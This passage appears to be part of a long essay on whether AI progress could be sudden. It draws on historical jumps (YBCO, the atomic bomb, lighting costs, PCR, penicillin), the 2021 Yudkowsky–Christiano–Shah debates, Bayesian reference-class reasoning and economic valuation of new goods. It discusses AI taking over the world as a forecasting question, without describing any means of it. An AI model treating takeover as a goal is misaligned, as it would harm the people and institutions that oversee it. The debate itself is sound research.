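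YBCO was also the first superconductor to work above 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier materials needed. People had good reason to expect a new industry, but the new materials were brittle ceramics, and turning them into long, flexible wire that could carry a large current took many years. Gambino, Di Eugenio and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion-driven orthorhombic to tetragonal transition in YBa2Cu3O7*, note that defects in the crystal can weaken or destroy YBCO's superconductivity.

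Most hospital MRI scanners still use an older metal alloy cooled with helium. High-temperature superconductors carry power in a few short cables, such as a one-kilometre line that opened in Essen, Germany, in 2014. In 2021 engineers tested a powerful fusion magnet wound from tape made of close relatives of YBCO, and Gambino and colleagues describe renewed interest in such magnets. These uses may become important, but nearly 40 years after the jump, ordinary power grids still use copper and aluminium.

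A working atomic bomb needed only a few kilograms of the new material and was useful the first time it went off. To replace copper in a power grid, a superconductor has to be made into thousands of kilometres of wire that is cheaper to install and run. YBCO greatly improved one property of the wire, but that didn't make the wire as a whole a better purchase than copper.

### Power over other countries

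A physical jump, a sudden fall in price and a jump in power over others are separate events. The superconductor YBCO was a physical jump that had little effect on prices. With nuclear weapons, the physical jump came in 1945, and the clear fall in price came after the factories were running. The change in power depended on how many bombs the United States could make, whether it could deliver them, and how soon anyone could respond.

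A large gain in destructive power can also come without new physics. In March 1945, American commanders sent their B-29s over Japanese cities at night, at about 7,000 feet instead of 30,000, with incendiaries instead of high explosive. The planes were the same as before, and incendiary bombs were not new. In ten days the Americans burned 31 square miles, about five times the area that the two atomic bombs later destroyed, and lost 22 planes in 1,595 flights.

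The American monopoly on atomic bombs was also much shorter than the physical jump might suggest. In energy per kilogram, the first American bombs were 7,000 years ahead of the old trend, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb only four years later, in August 1949. Brodie had written in 1946 that the monopoly was bound to be short-lived. That year the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe thought that almost any industrial country could start making bombs in about five years. The War Department expected the United States to be the only country with significant numbers of bombs for perhaps eight to fifteen years.

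A country can cancel a rival's nuclear advantage with fewer bombs than the rival has. Oppenheimer had called the atomic bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie answered that this was true only if the attacker did not need to fear retaliation. Victory would not be worth even a good chance of losing the attacker's own cities, so it would matter relatively little which side had more bombs.

Four years can still be long enough to do enormous harm, and a project that improved faster than its rivals could make a short lead permanent. But the bomb's history shows that the number of years by which an invention beats its trend is a poor guide to how long its owner will stay ahead. AI Impacts' count of large jumps includes YBCO and the atomic bomb once each, so a forecaster who wants the odds that one group will suddenly gain power over everyone else would need a different count.

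## Whether a new kind of technology falls outside the comparison

Bensinger's objection that each technology works in its own way is strongest for a new kind of technology, such as the first atomic bomb. Shah largely agrees about the bomb, but he thinks forecasters should rely on the historical record until they learn something specific that sets the new technology apart. They argued about this for five days in September 2021, in a discussion that Christiano, Ngo and colleagues later published.

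### The superbomb of 1800

Bensinger imagined an alien who tells someone in 1800 that totally new physics will let people build bombs able to destroy at least a city. The person then has to estimate how likely the first such bomb is to ignite the atmosphere or destroy the Earth in some other way. Bensinger thought the history of ships and buildings was almost useless for this estimate. The bomb's power depends on how it works, so the person should try to reason about the physics. He accepted that someone in 1800 might have found reasons to suspect that the Earth would survive, but not to be confident of it.

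He meant this as a parallel to AI. Some people give a very low probability to the sudden arrival of vastly superhuman AI because nothing with so large an effect has happened before. By the same reasoning, they would have been nearly certain in 1800 that the bomb would not destroy the Earth. Bensinger thought such confidence was plainly wrong.

Shah answered that if 1 technology in 20 had an immediate and enormous effect, someone who knows nothing else about superbombs should start with about a 5% chance that they would too. Learning that they involve "totally new physics" should then move that person away from 5%. Shah agreed that reference classes become harder to use at that point, though he wouldn't discard them entirely. He also started at about 5% for AI, but he had seen no detail that should move him far from it.

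He illustrated this with a random sentence generator that produces the claim that Alice, a real person somewhere in the United States, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing else about Alice can put the probability below 10% and bet accordingly. Learning that she loves Halloween should raise it a little, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot. Other people's homes are a sensible guide to Alice's until one has better information about hers.

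Bensinger preferred the example of a customer looking for a particular book in a bookshop, who would be foolish to worry that most shops don't sell books. Similarly, he thinks that once people know they are building something like a new kind of human, they should ignore how rarely inventions in general have let anyone take over the world.

But the customer can ignore shops in general only because he knows something about bookshops. If half the bookshops he has visited stocked books of this kind, his chances are about even. Nobody has a similar record of invented minds. Bensinger relies instead on humans, the one case in which general intelligence did take over the world. He argues that this makes a takeover by AI much less absurd than a takeover by a coffee company, since no drink has ever taken over the world and it is hard to see how one could. That seems right, but it is better evidence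 that AI could become extremely powerful than that it would do so suddenly.

Shah asked what made human-level AI special, since nobody would expect anything strange the first time a conventional bomb was big enough to demolish a football stadium or a bridge was longer than ten metres. Bensinger replied that people can do biochemistry and particle physics although their ancestors never needed to, and that he expected AI eventually to generalise in a similar way. He said he wasn't claiming that intelligence involved mysterious physics. He suggested a closer parallel would be a bomb that used processes like those in the Sun.

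Shah said this would help someone in 1800 who already knew that the Sun couldn't be an ordinary fire, but he did not see why the human brain was a different kind of thing from existing neural networks. He also warned that the phrase "processes like the ones found in the Sun" could mislead people into assuming that the processes are unfamiliar, because otherwise nobody would have mentioned the Sun. He thought comparisons between AI and the human brain had a similar effect.

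### How much novelty should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives this disagreement an exact form:

odds of a jump after learning a detail = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common the detail is among technologies that jump, divided by how common it is among those that don't. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 technologies jump (5%), and that 40 of those 50 involve new physics (80%), compared with 95 of the other 950 (10%). The likelihood ratio is then 8. Of the 135 technologies that involve new physics, 40 jump, so learning that a technology involves new physics raises the probability that it jumps from 5% to about 30%.

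| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 33% |
| 8 | 30% | 67% |
| 19 | 50% | 83% |
| 171 | 90% | 98% |

Shah's position on AI amounts to a ratio near 1, and Bensinger's remark that in a bookshop the base rate "just goes out the window" to one so large that the starting figure hardly matters. The two could agree completely about the history of technology and still reach very different conclusions about AI.

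The figures of 80% and 10% are invented, and nobody in the exchange offered real ones. To find them, someone would have to count both the technologies that used new physics and improved gradually and the famous ones that jumped. Some would be hard to classify. The MOSFET, for example, depended on the quantum physics of solids but may not have been a jump. The ratio also depends on what counts as a jump. New physics may be better evidence of a physical jump than of a sudden change in the world, as high-temperature superconductors showed.

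It also matters who is calling the technology new. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said he didn't see how he could give the kind of jump Bensinger had in mind more than a 5% chance without doing the same for a huge number of start-ups. Each says it is about to revolutionise its industry and has a plausible story that depends on facts about its own field. Karnofsky pointed out that Peter Thiel, a very successful investor, had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology, and that as far as he knew, none had come close to achieving them.

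Suppose every start-up that transforms its industry says in advance that it has found something new, and 90% of the others say so too. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.1, and the claim raises a 5% probability to 5.5%. Evidence that outsiders can check is much stronger. Early in 1939, physicists measured the energy released when a uranium nucleus split, and few failed inventions could have offered comparable evidence. Karnofsky thought he had good reasons to believe that AI might take over the world, and that these reasons didn't apply to most ventures. But he had difficulty justifying the sudden jump, and could say only that general intelligence is "different".

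### What the old cases are still good for

Richard Ngo found Bensinger's argument fairly compelling, but thought Bensinger underrated history as evidence, for three reasons. First, fields that look unrelated may have deep similarities that nobody yet understands, just as the laws of statistics apply to many different subjects. Second, history is evidence about human effort and insight. If great leaps of insight are rare, people are more likely to reach AGI by a route that doesn't need one, provided such a route exists. Third, past forecasts may reveal predictable mistakes. If people usually exaggerate how much a new technology differs from earlier ones, they may be doing so again with AI.

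Bensinger answered that in the superbomb case all this would be practically useless compared with even a little uncertain physics. People might well take the route to a bomb that needed less insight, but the size of the explosion would depend on how the bomb worked either way. Knowing that people had overestimated the first steam engine wouldn't help much either. He wasn't sure that people overestimate prototypes in general, and he thought someone in 1800 would do better to work on the physics than to weigh one possible bias against another.

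This is convincing about the size of an explosion, but a forecast of takeoff also depends on what people build beforehand, and Ngo's point about effort is more useful there. If researchers can reach AGI through many modest improvements, they will probably build weaker systems on the way, some of which may be valuable. Evidence about how inventors usually work can help predict whether something slightly worse than AGI will come first, though not what AGI will be able to do.

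Shah agreed with Bensinger's answer. He thought most of their disagreement was about whether AGI involves anything like totally new physics. He guessed that it didn't, and was more confident of this if AGI was going to arrive soon. He would still use the historical record to estimate how often a new technology involves something so unfamiliar.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, explained the difference by comparing AI to the Wright brothers' first flight. Christiano thought AI had already reached the equivalent point with AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and was now in the long period of improvement that follows. Yudkowsky thought researchers still lacked some large insights and would probably make fast progress once they had them. On this account, both sides could accept the same history of aviation and disagree only about how far along AI is.

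### When the process behind a trend changes

A trend can also break because the process that produces it changes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, took this argument from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the curve came from a period when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank gave that up to push unemployment lower, employers and workers came to expect inflation and planned for it, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded in 1976 that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model the people whose decisions produce the curve.

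Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months. He had once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart continued the trend until a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this treated the trend as more basic than the engineers behind it, since chips should improve faster if the engineers think faster.

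Suppose computer speeds double every 18 months while human researchers do the work, and that the researchers then begin to run on the computers they are designing. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes nine months and the one after that four and a half:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

On this naive calculation, speeds would become infinite after three years. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this would happen, because chips would reach physical limits and new machinery takes time to build. He draws only the rough conclusion that research should go much faster. As an extreme case, he imagines minds a million times faster than ours. In about 21 hours, they would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing, so they would be unlikely to need 18 months to develop their next chip.

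Hanson disagreed. He thought it was far too easy to invent hidden quantities, such as the underlying difficulty of designing chips, and that people should test such ideas on familiar subjects before applying them to distant ones. He also predicted that people would give reasons why their own case was an exception, as investors did during the dotcom boom. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, but he thought well-measured curves were no safer to rely on if the process behind them was about to change.

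The Lucas critique is a strong objection to extending today's trends into a period when AI does the research. It has less force against the calibration argument, because human engineers will do most of the work of building the first AI that can replace them. Christiano also expects research to accelerate. He told Yudkowsky that once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He expects AI to help researchers a little, then a lot, and then to do most of the research itself, so the process behind the trend would change gradually. Lucas's argument is a reason to distrust the old rate of progress, but it doesn't show that the change will be abrupt.

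### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky says he doesn't rely much on base rates, but he keeps returning to one precedent. A few million years after their ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, humans had language and science and dominated the planet. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes this as the evidence people usually give for discontinuous progress in AI.

Yudkowsky infers from human evolution that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain can produce a mind that handles a vastly wider range of problems. Natural selection adds genes slowly, and the genes it added to our ancestors had to be useful for things like making hand axes and outwitting other people. Yet people with the resulting brain could learn metallurgy and build nuclear power plants.

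Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology. Chimpanzees are nearly useless to an employer because nothing ever selected them to be useful, and a trait that has only been a side effect of selection can change very quickly. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expects usefulness to improve much more steadily.

Shah illustrated this in the comments on Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A physics student may know no abstract algebra for years, then need it for research into general relativity and learn it quickly because of their earlier training. Anyone who tested only the student's algebra would see a sudden jump, even though the student's physics had improved gradually.

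Christiano also used Bayes' rule to limit how much the human case can prove. Suppose his explanation is correct with probability *p* if intelligence improves like other technologies, and that it would make a gap between chimpanzees and humans certain. The gap then had a probability of at least *p* even if there is nothing special about intelligence. It follows that:

likelihood ratio in favour of intelligence being special ≤ 1 ÷ *p*

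If *p* is 50%, the human precedent can at most double the odds, raising a 5% probability to just under 10%. The limit is 17% if *p* is 25%, and 51% if *p* is 5%. Yudkowsky answered that theories which explain away the few awkward cases often don't deserve a high prior probability.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that progress might look different when people deliberately select for general ability. But Yudkowsky's main reply, in their September 2021 exchange, was that if a small change to a brain can make it much more general, AI researchers may find a similar change, regardless of why that change evolved. For a slow takeoff, they would first have to find a system general enough to double the world economy over four years, but not general enough to build a much better AI in that time. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a system.

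The human precedent makes it more plausible that AI researchers could find an abrupt improvement. It doesn't show that they will find one before they find more gradual improvements, because evolution took only one path and wasn't selecting for useful minds.

### Did brains jump, or did culture?

Another reply is that human brains didn't suddenly improve. During the 2021 discussion, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, summarised the view that our ancestors' brains merely became good enough for people to pass on what they learned, and that the knowledge accumulated over many generations eventually let people build spaceships.

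Accumulation of this kind can start quite suddenly. Ngo gives the example of people copying a skill from one another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of attempts until one fails is 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). That is 10 attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. A small improvement in copying can therefore make knowledge last much longer. One reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so people might become able to pass on fishing long before house-building. The number of skills they could pass on might then grow smoothly. Ngo thought this was a good point, but said accuracy probably matters more when some skills depend on others.

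Culture supports Christiano's argument only if evolution had been neglecting something useful. Ngo very roughly estimated a 45% chance that this neglect explains why other animals have so little culture. Evolution could neglect culture because, for instance, language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and an animal that teaches others may gain little from it. He gave a 40% chance that culture isn't much use until a species has other abilities, and a 15% chance that cultural skills are too complex to evolve easily.

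Ngo also gave only a 50% probability to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along, and 30% to the claim that AI developers will keep pursuing whatever makes their systems more capable. A reader pointed out that if Christiano's reply needs both claims to be true, and they are independent, it has only a 15% chance of working. The reader thought this should have moved Ngo a long way towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo said it had moved him only a little, because an argument this detailed leaves out most of the relevant considerations and may be about the wrong question.

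Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* gives a different reason to doubt the precedent. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but their genes don't record it, so most of it is lost when they die. Culture let humans keep far more of what each generation learned, and their abilities grew rapidly. AI developers already save what a system learns in training and can copy it exactly. If the human leap came from removing a handicap that AI doesn't have, there is no reason to expect AI to make the same leap. Pope's argument concerns only this precedent, so it doesn't rule out a different kind of leap.

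Christiano thinks the timing of human evolution even favours his view. By his estimate, early humans were clever enough to develop civilisation within a few hundred thousand years, about as long as evolution was taking to make brains noticeably better. A cleverer species would have evolved and overtaken us if culture had developed much more slowly, and if it had developed much faster, a less clever ancestor would have developed civilisation before us. Culture therefore took over from evolution when it was about as fast. He expects AI to overtake human researchers in the same way, when it improves at about the speed they can manage, though he is less sure of the argument for evolution than for AI.

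### Reference class tennis

Forecasting from similar cases has a good record in everyday life. Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023) includes the psychologist's own account of writing a textbook with several colleagues in the 1970s. They guessed that it would take around two years. Kahneman asked an expert on the team how similar groups had done, and he said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert already knew this when he made the same optimistic guess as everyone else. The book took eight years, within the range for the similar groups that had finished.

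*Inside outside view* describes an experiment in which students who pictured how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Students who simply gave an estimate expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so picturing the details made the forecasts worse.

Yudkowsky accepts such results, but points out that one year's Christmas shopping is much like the next. He expects the method to work less well when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. One warning sign is that people each find a different reference class obvious. Kurzweil compared the arrival of superhuman AI with Moore's law, Hanson compared it with earlier economic transitions such as the beginning of farming, and an online commenter compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which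 have a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky says he has some idea of how to test competing theories about causes, but that people who disagree about reference classes end up keeping their own and refusing to argue further.

Christiano said his own reliance on past progress was simple. He thought Yudkowsky must do something similar, or the steady improvement of batteries and solar panels would surprise him every year. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't understand when gradualists thought their rule applied. A sceptic might compare their rule to one that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, where people decide whether an occasion is Heady partly by checking how the coin landed. The same suspicion applies to anyone who decides that a technology was "totally new" only after it has jumped.

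*Multitudinous outside views* explains why a base rate can't remove this problem. To choose a reference class, a forecaster must have some idea of which similarities matter. That idea usually comes from a theory about how the technologies work, and people use reference classes in the hope of avoiding such theories.

Forecasters can avoid circular reasoning by choosing the features before checking the results. The features might include whether a technology fails completely until every part is in place, or whether many well-funded teams are already working on it. People who don't know which technologies jumped could then classify each one using only what was known before the outcome. If jumps were much more common among technologies with a certain feature, forecasters would have a likelihood ratio that didn't depend on their hopes or fears about AI.

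The result would still be imprecise. AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 of its 38 trends. Suppose a feature turned up in 8 of those trends and in 3 of the other 26. It would be nearly six times as common among the trends with jumps, enough to raise a probability of 5% to about 23%. But with so few cases, the 95% range for the ratio runs from about 2 to 18, so the raised probability could be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Even this range assumes that the 38 trends are independent, which they aren't.

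Forecasts made in advance are another test. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down how it thinks effort turns into intelligence, so that others could see which past observations would contradict it. Christiano was glad to have on record his prediction that machine learning would become less jumpy, and said he could change his mind about which forecasting habits work better. But both sides expect most years to be uneventful, so years of correct forecasts about ordinary progress would be weak evidence of who is right about the exceptional case.

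## Putting a price on a capability that did not exist before

Some capabilities seem too new for any reference class because nothing earlier did the same job. Going from none to some is an infinite increase, and a series with no earlier values can't show how many years of progress arrived at once. Economists face a similar problem whenever a new product goes on sale. A cost-of-living index compares this year's prices with last year's, and the new product had no price last year.

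No product, whether a drug or a breakfast cereal, can be bought at any price before it is invented. The fact that no amount of gold could buy penicillin in 1800 therefore isn't enough to set a technology apart, and it doesn't show how much gold people would have been willing to pay.

### The price at which nobody buys

In 1940, the economist John Hicks suggested treating a product that doesn't exist yet as if it were on sale at its reservation price, a price just high enough that nobody would buy it. For buyers, the product's invention then has the same effect as a price cut from the reservation price to the price in the shops.

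Suppose a new kind of lamp sells for $10 and people buy 400 a year. At higher prices they would buy fewer, with sales falling in a straight line and reaching zero at $15. The keenest buyer would have paid almost $15, and so gains almost $5 by paying $10. The least keen gains almost nothing, and the average gain is $2.50:

gain = ½ × (reservation price − actual price) × quantity = ½ × $5 × 400 = $1,000

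Lamp sales have grown from 0 to 400, an infinite ratio, but the benefit to buyers is $1,000 a year, a quarter of what they spend on the lamps.

Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, applied Hicks's idea to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a cereal that General Mills launched in 1989. Its reservation price was about twice its actual price, even though shops already sold other kinds of Cheerios. He estimated that the official price index for cereal might be about 25% too high because it ignored the benefit of new brands. The estimate fell to about 20% when he allowed for General Mills' ability to charge more for its older brands once it also owned the new one.

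The weakness of the method is that nobody has seen how people behave near the reservation price. Diewert and Feenstra (2019), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, consider a demand curve on which every 1% rise in price cuts sales by the same percentage, σ. Some people then keep buying however high the price goes, so the reservation price is infinite. The gain is still finite as long as σ is greater than 1:

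gain = spending ÷ (σ − 1)

An infinite reservation price doesn't imply an infinite benefit. In the lamp example, σ is 2 at the price of $10. If it were 2 at every price, no price would reduce demand to zero, but the gain would be $4,000, four times the straight-line answer. The calculated benefit would be infinite if σ were 1 or less at every price. But with σ below 1, people would spend more and more as the price rose, until they ran out of money.

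Diewert and Feenstra also tried two kinds of demand curve on sales of frozen juice from one grocery store. The estimated gain from new products was more than five times as large with one curve as with the other. If the choice of curve matters this much for juice, an estimate for something unlike anything on sale could be wrong by much more.

Diewert, Fox and Schreyer (2019), in *Experimental Economics and the New Goods Problem*, suggest another approach, which is to run experiments that ask households how much compensation they would need to give up a new product. That amount can differ greatly from what they would pay for it. Nobody can pay more than they own, but someone who needs a drug to stay alive might refuse any sum to go without it. In that sense some things have no finite price. Water is one of them, so this doesn't distinguish new goods from old ones either.

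### What an hour of light cost

In the mid-1990s, the economist William Nordhaus used a light meter to compare very different sources of light. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of wood, which gave a dim, flickering light for three hours. An eggcupful of sesame oil in a Roman lamp burned all day and gave a brighter light.

He measured light in lumen-hours. A lumen is a unit of how much light a source gives off, and a candle gives about 13. He then calculated the labour price of light, which is how long people had to work to buy a given amount of it. This avoids comparing the money of different centuries.

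| Source of light | What 60 hours of work bought, as light from one modern bulb |
|---|---|
| Prehistoric wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Babylonian lamp oil | about 1.5 hours |
| Tallow candles, 18th century | about 10 hours |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten-filament bulb, 1920 | over 5 months |
| Filament bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

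The Babylonian figure follows from Nautilus' *Drowning in Light* (2014), which reports that an hour of light from a 75-watt bulb would have taken 41 hours of work. The others follow from the BBC's account. Much of the improvement came from getting more light out of the same energy. According to Nordhaus's figures in HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, a whale-wax candle produced 0.1 lumens per watt, an electric bulb of 1883 produced 2.6, and a compact fluorescent of 1992 produced 68.

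Official price indexes missed nearly all of the fall in the price of light. *The Trouble with GDP* (2017) explains that Nordhaus also calculated the price of light in the conventional way, by adding up price changes in the things people bought to make it. By that method, light became three to five times more expensive between 1800 and 1992, while the price of a lumen-hour actually fell more than a hundredfold. The economist Paul Ormerod reports that the conventional index overstated the change in price by a factor of 900 to 1,600, which implies that the true price fell about 300-fold.

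The error arises when households switch from one device to another. A conventional index tracks the price of candles and later of bulbs, but it doesn't count the bulb's extra light as a fall in price. The error is smaller for products that change less. *The Price of Nails since 1700* finds that nails became about 15 times cheaper, relative to other consumer goods, between the mid-1700s and the mid-20th century. A nail did much the same job at the end of that period as at the beginning.

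A candle and a fluorescent bulb work on different principles, but they can be compared in lumen-hours because people buy both for light. A new kind of technology can therefore still have a long record of predecessors if it supplies something people were already buying.

A common scale also lets us look for jumps. Between 1920 and 1990, the amount of light an hour's work could buy grew by roughly 4.5% a year. Compact fluorescents then multiplied it by five in about two years, which AI Impacts' formula would count as a jump of more than 30 years of progress at the earlier rate. But fluorescent tubes had been on sale since 1938 and compact ones since about 1980, so the apparent jump is probably due to the series having so few dates.

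Lumen-hours also leave out other things people care about. A wood fire cooks food and keeps its owner warm, and an electric bulb doesn't smell or drip. A bigger omission is the value of new uses. Fouquet (2017) estimated the benefits of new heating, transport and lighting technologies in the 19th and 20th centuries. He found that some, such as buses and gas heating, mostly replaced older ways of doing the same thing and added little, while the large gains came when lighting and transport let people live differently. The price of a lumen-hour shows how cheap light became, but not what it was worth to be able to read or work every evening. A demand curve for light would include that benefit, if it could be estimated accurately.

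### Copying DNA

For some inventions, it is hard to find an earlier product that did the same job. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which the biochemist Kary Mullis devised in 1983, copies a chosen stretch of DNA. Each round of heating and cooling can double the number of copies, so 30 rounds can turn one molecule into about a billion within hours. Nuño Sempere counted PCR as a big jump in his survey of 50 technologies, because it made possible DNA evidence in trials, HIV tests and the study of ancient DNA.

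All three had begun without it. Biologists could already copy DNA by inserting it into bacteria and growing them, but this was slow and laborious. In 1984, researchers used this method to study DNA from the museum skin of a quagga, an extinct kind of zebra. The first blood tests for HIV detected antibodies rather than the virus's genes, and British police used an older form of DNA fingerprinting in 1986.

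The most a laboratory would pay for PCR on a routine job, its reservation price, is what the bacterial method would have cost in materials and staff time. If the sample is a trace of dried blood too small for the old methods, that limit does not apply, and the laboratory would pay up to what the answer was worth.

In 1991, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche also put a price on PCR as a whole when it bought the patents for $300 million. That sum reflects what the company expected to earn from the patents. It doesn't include the full value of PCR to a prisoner whom a DNA test later cleared.

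### Secrets between strangers

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and governments sent keys by courier. It wasn't clear there was any other way. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets two strangers agree on a key over a line that others are tapping. This was the beginning of public-key cryptography, in which each person can publish one key and keep a matching one secret.

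For two embassies, the cost of a courier is a reasonable guide to the reservation price. It is a poor guide for a large network. If 1,000 people all want to write to each other privately, they need a separate shared key for every pair:

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 keys

With public-key cryptography, 1,000 people need only 1,000 pairs of keys to communicate privately with one another. Suppose an online shopper would pay up to $1 to keep a card number private, and a courier costs $30. Nobody buys at that price, so past sales would show no demand. Once software does the job for almost nothing, millions of people use it. The ratio of new use to old is infinite because the old use was zero, but each shopper gains at most $1 per purchase.

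Even public-key cryptography had a weaker precursor. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student, devised a scheme in which an eavesdropper's work grows with the square of the users' work. If the users do a million steps, the eavesdropper needs about a trillion, which is a real advantage but much smaller than later methods offer. Staff at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had also discovered the main public-key methods by 1974, but kept them secret until 1997. GCHQ never sold the methods, so no one could have learned of them from prices.

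### Penicillin against arsenic

Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths. In AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020), the largest departure from the trend between 1916 and 2015 equaled only five years of progress at the previous rate. It came around 1940, two years before the United States had made enough penicillin to treat ten people.

Before penicillin, doctors treated syphilis with arsenic and bismuth. This treatment reportedly cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it, but it took about a year of injections and could poison them. Perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish the course.

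The older treatment would then cure about 23 of every 100 patients (90% of 25). Penicillin's early success rate was about 85%, though American doctors soon saw it fall to 60%. AI Impacts warns that it hasn't checked whether the old and new success rates mean the same thing. In *Penicillin and syphilis*, Grace (2015) thought that if penicillin did treat four times as many patients, the gain might equal at least 30 years of progress. But she was puzzled that so many people had abandoned the older treatment, since untreated syphilis killed between 8% and 58% of patients.

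AI Impacts later investigated further and tentatively guessed that penicillin was not a large jump even when the time and suffering involved in treatment are counted along with its price. The first arsenic drug, introduced in 1910, had already been an enormous improvement over mercury, which doctors often gave for years and which killed many patients without clearly helping the rest.

A price is more informative here than a count of deaths. A patient who was equally sure of a cure either way would still pay a lot to avoid a year of arsenic injections, and that payment would reflect lost wages and side effects as well as the drug. But the earliest penicillin prices would have been misleading because so little was available. In March 1942 a single patient used half the American supply, and doctors recovered unused penicillin from patients' urine. Hicks's method can allow for such shortages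 by estimating the price at which people would want only the amount available.

### What one more unit is worth

J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology, argues in Foresight Institute's *The heavily-loaded takeoff* that a huge increase in capability may add much less value than its size suggests. People put a scarce resource to its most valuable uses first, so each further unit goes to something less valuable. In a text editor, the first instructions the computer runs put words on the screen, but by the billionth it is animating the shine on a button. Hall estimates that the text editor on his home computer in about 1980 gave him at least 10% of the value of his current one, with perhaps one hundred-thousandth of the computing.

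On these figures, 100,000 times as much computing brought at most ten times the value. If value rose steadily as a power of computing, the relation would be:

value ∝ computing^0.2

Each tenfold increase in computing would then raise the value by less than 60%.

Light shows the same pattern. *Seven centuries of energy services* estimates that by 2000, light in the United Kingdom cost less than 1/3,000 of what it did in 1800, and the average person used 6,500 times as much. People buy light until a little more is worth only what it costs, so the last hour they bought in 2000 was worth less than 1/3,000 as much as the last hour in 1800. Spending on light per head had grown to at most a little over twice its 1800 level, while output per head had grown 15-fold, so light took up a smaller share of people's budgets.

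Hall's reasoning is weaker when a valuable use needs a minimum amount of capability, because the unit that reaches that minimum can be worth more than all the units before it. He says that people would have bought something more valuable first if it had been available, but sometimes it wasn't. Hall himself notes that his old computer couldn't produce a photorealistic picture at all, and he expects nanotechnology to make the difference between developing space and not developing it.

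Diminishing value also doesn't make progress gradual. If computing power rose 100,000-fold overnight, then by Hall's figures the value of text editing could still rise tenfold overnight. His forecast of a gentle takeoff depends on both diminishing returns and his expectation that AI and nanotechnology will spread at roughly the pace of the computer revolution. Economy-wide growth also depends on whether the cheap new capability can replace things that remain scarce.

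### Where prices stop working

The most a person would pay for something, their reservation price, depends on their wealth. Suppose two patients have the same fatal infection, and one owns $200 and the other $20,000. Both would give everything they own for the cure, so by this measure it is worth a hundred times more to the richer patient. If everyone became richer, the reservation price of most drugs would rise, even though the drugs would work no better.

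A demand curve also measures only the benefit to buyers. The price of nuclear explosive power to a government never included the loss to people in the target city, however cheap it became. The same problem arises with milder harms, such as street lighting keeping neighbours awake.

Prices are least useful for a capability that gives its owner power over the market itself. Suppose two firms, each worth $10 billion, bid for a device whose only use is to put the other firm out of business. Each would pay up to $10 billion to keep the other from getting it, so the device could sell for as much as that even though it adds nothing to what the economy produces.

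If the device let its owner take anything from anyone, a selfish owner would not sell it at any price, because the buyer could take the money back. Hicks's method assumes that the owners of other goods can refuse to part with them, and this device would make that assumption false. It would have no finite price because of the power it gives its owner, not because it is new. PCR was also new, but Hoffmann-La Roche could buy the rights for $300 million because both sides expected the courts to enforce the sale.

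## Whether one technology can grow apart from the rest of the economy

The imaginary factory that copied itself from ore and sunlight was incommensurable with the rest of the economy because it needed no inputs from other industries that could limit its growth. Real technologies use inputs from other industries, so whether one could grow apart from the rest of the economy depends on how easily it could replace those inputs.

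### Two inputs

Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With two equally important inputs, it is:

Y = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is total output. A is the amount of whatever the new technology supplies, such as computing, and B is the amount of everything else. Each input has a weight of one half. σ is the elasticity of substitution. If A becomes 1% cheaper relative to B, firms use about σ% more of A relative to B. ρ is σ rewritten as an exponent.

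Both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1. Suppose that A then grows while B stays where it is. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and output approaches a ceiling:

Y = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ A + ½), which approaches 2 as A grows without limit

If σ is 2, ρ is ½, and a 10,000-fold rise in A gives:

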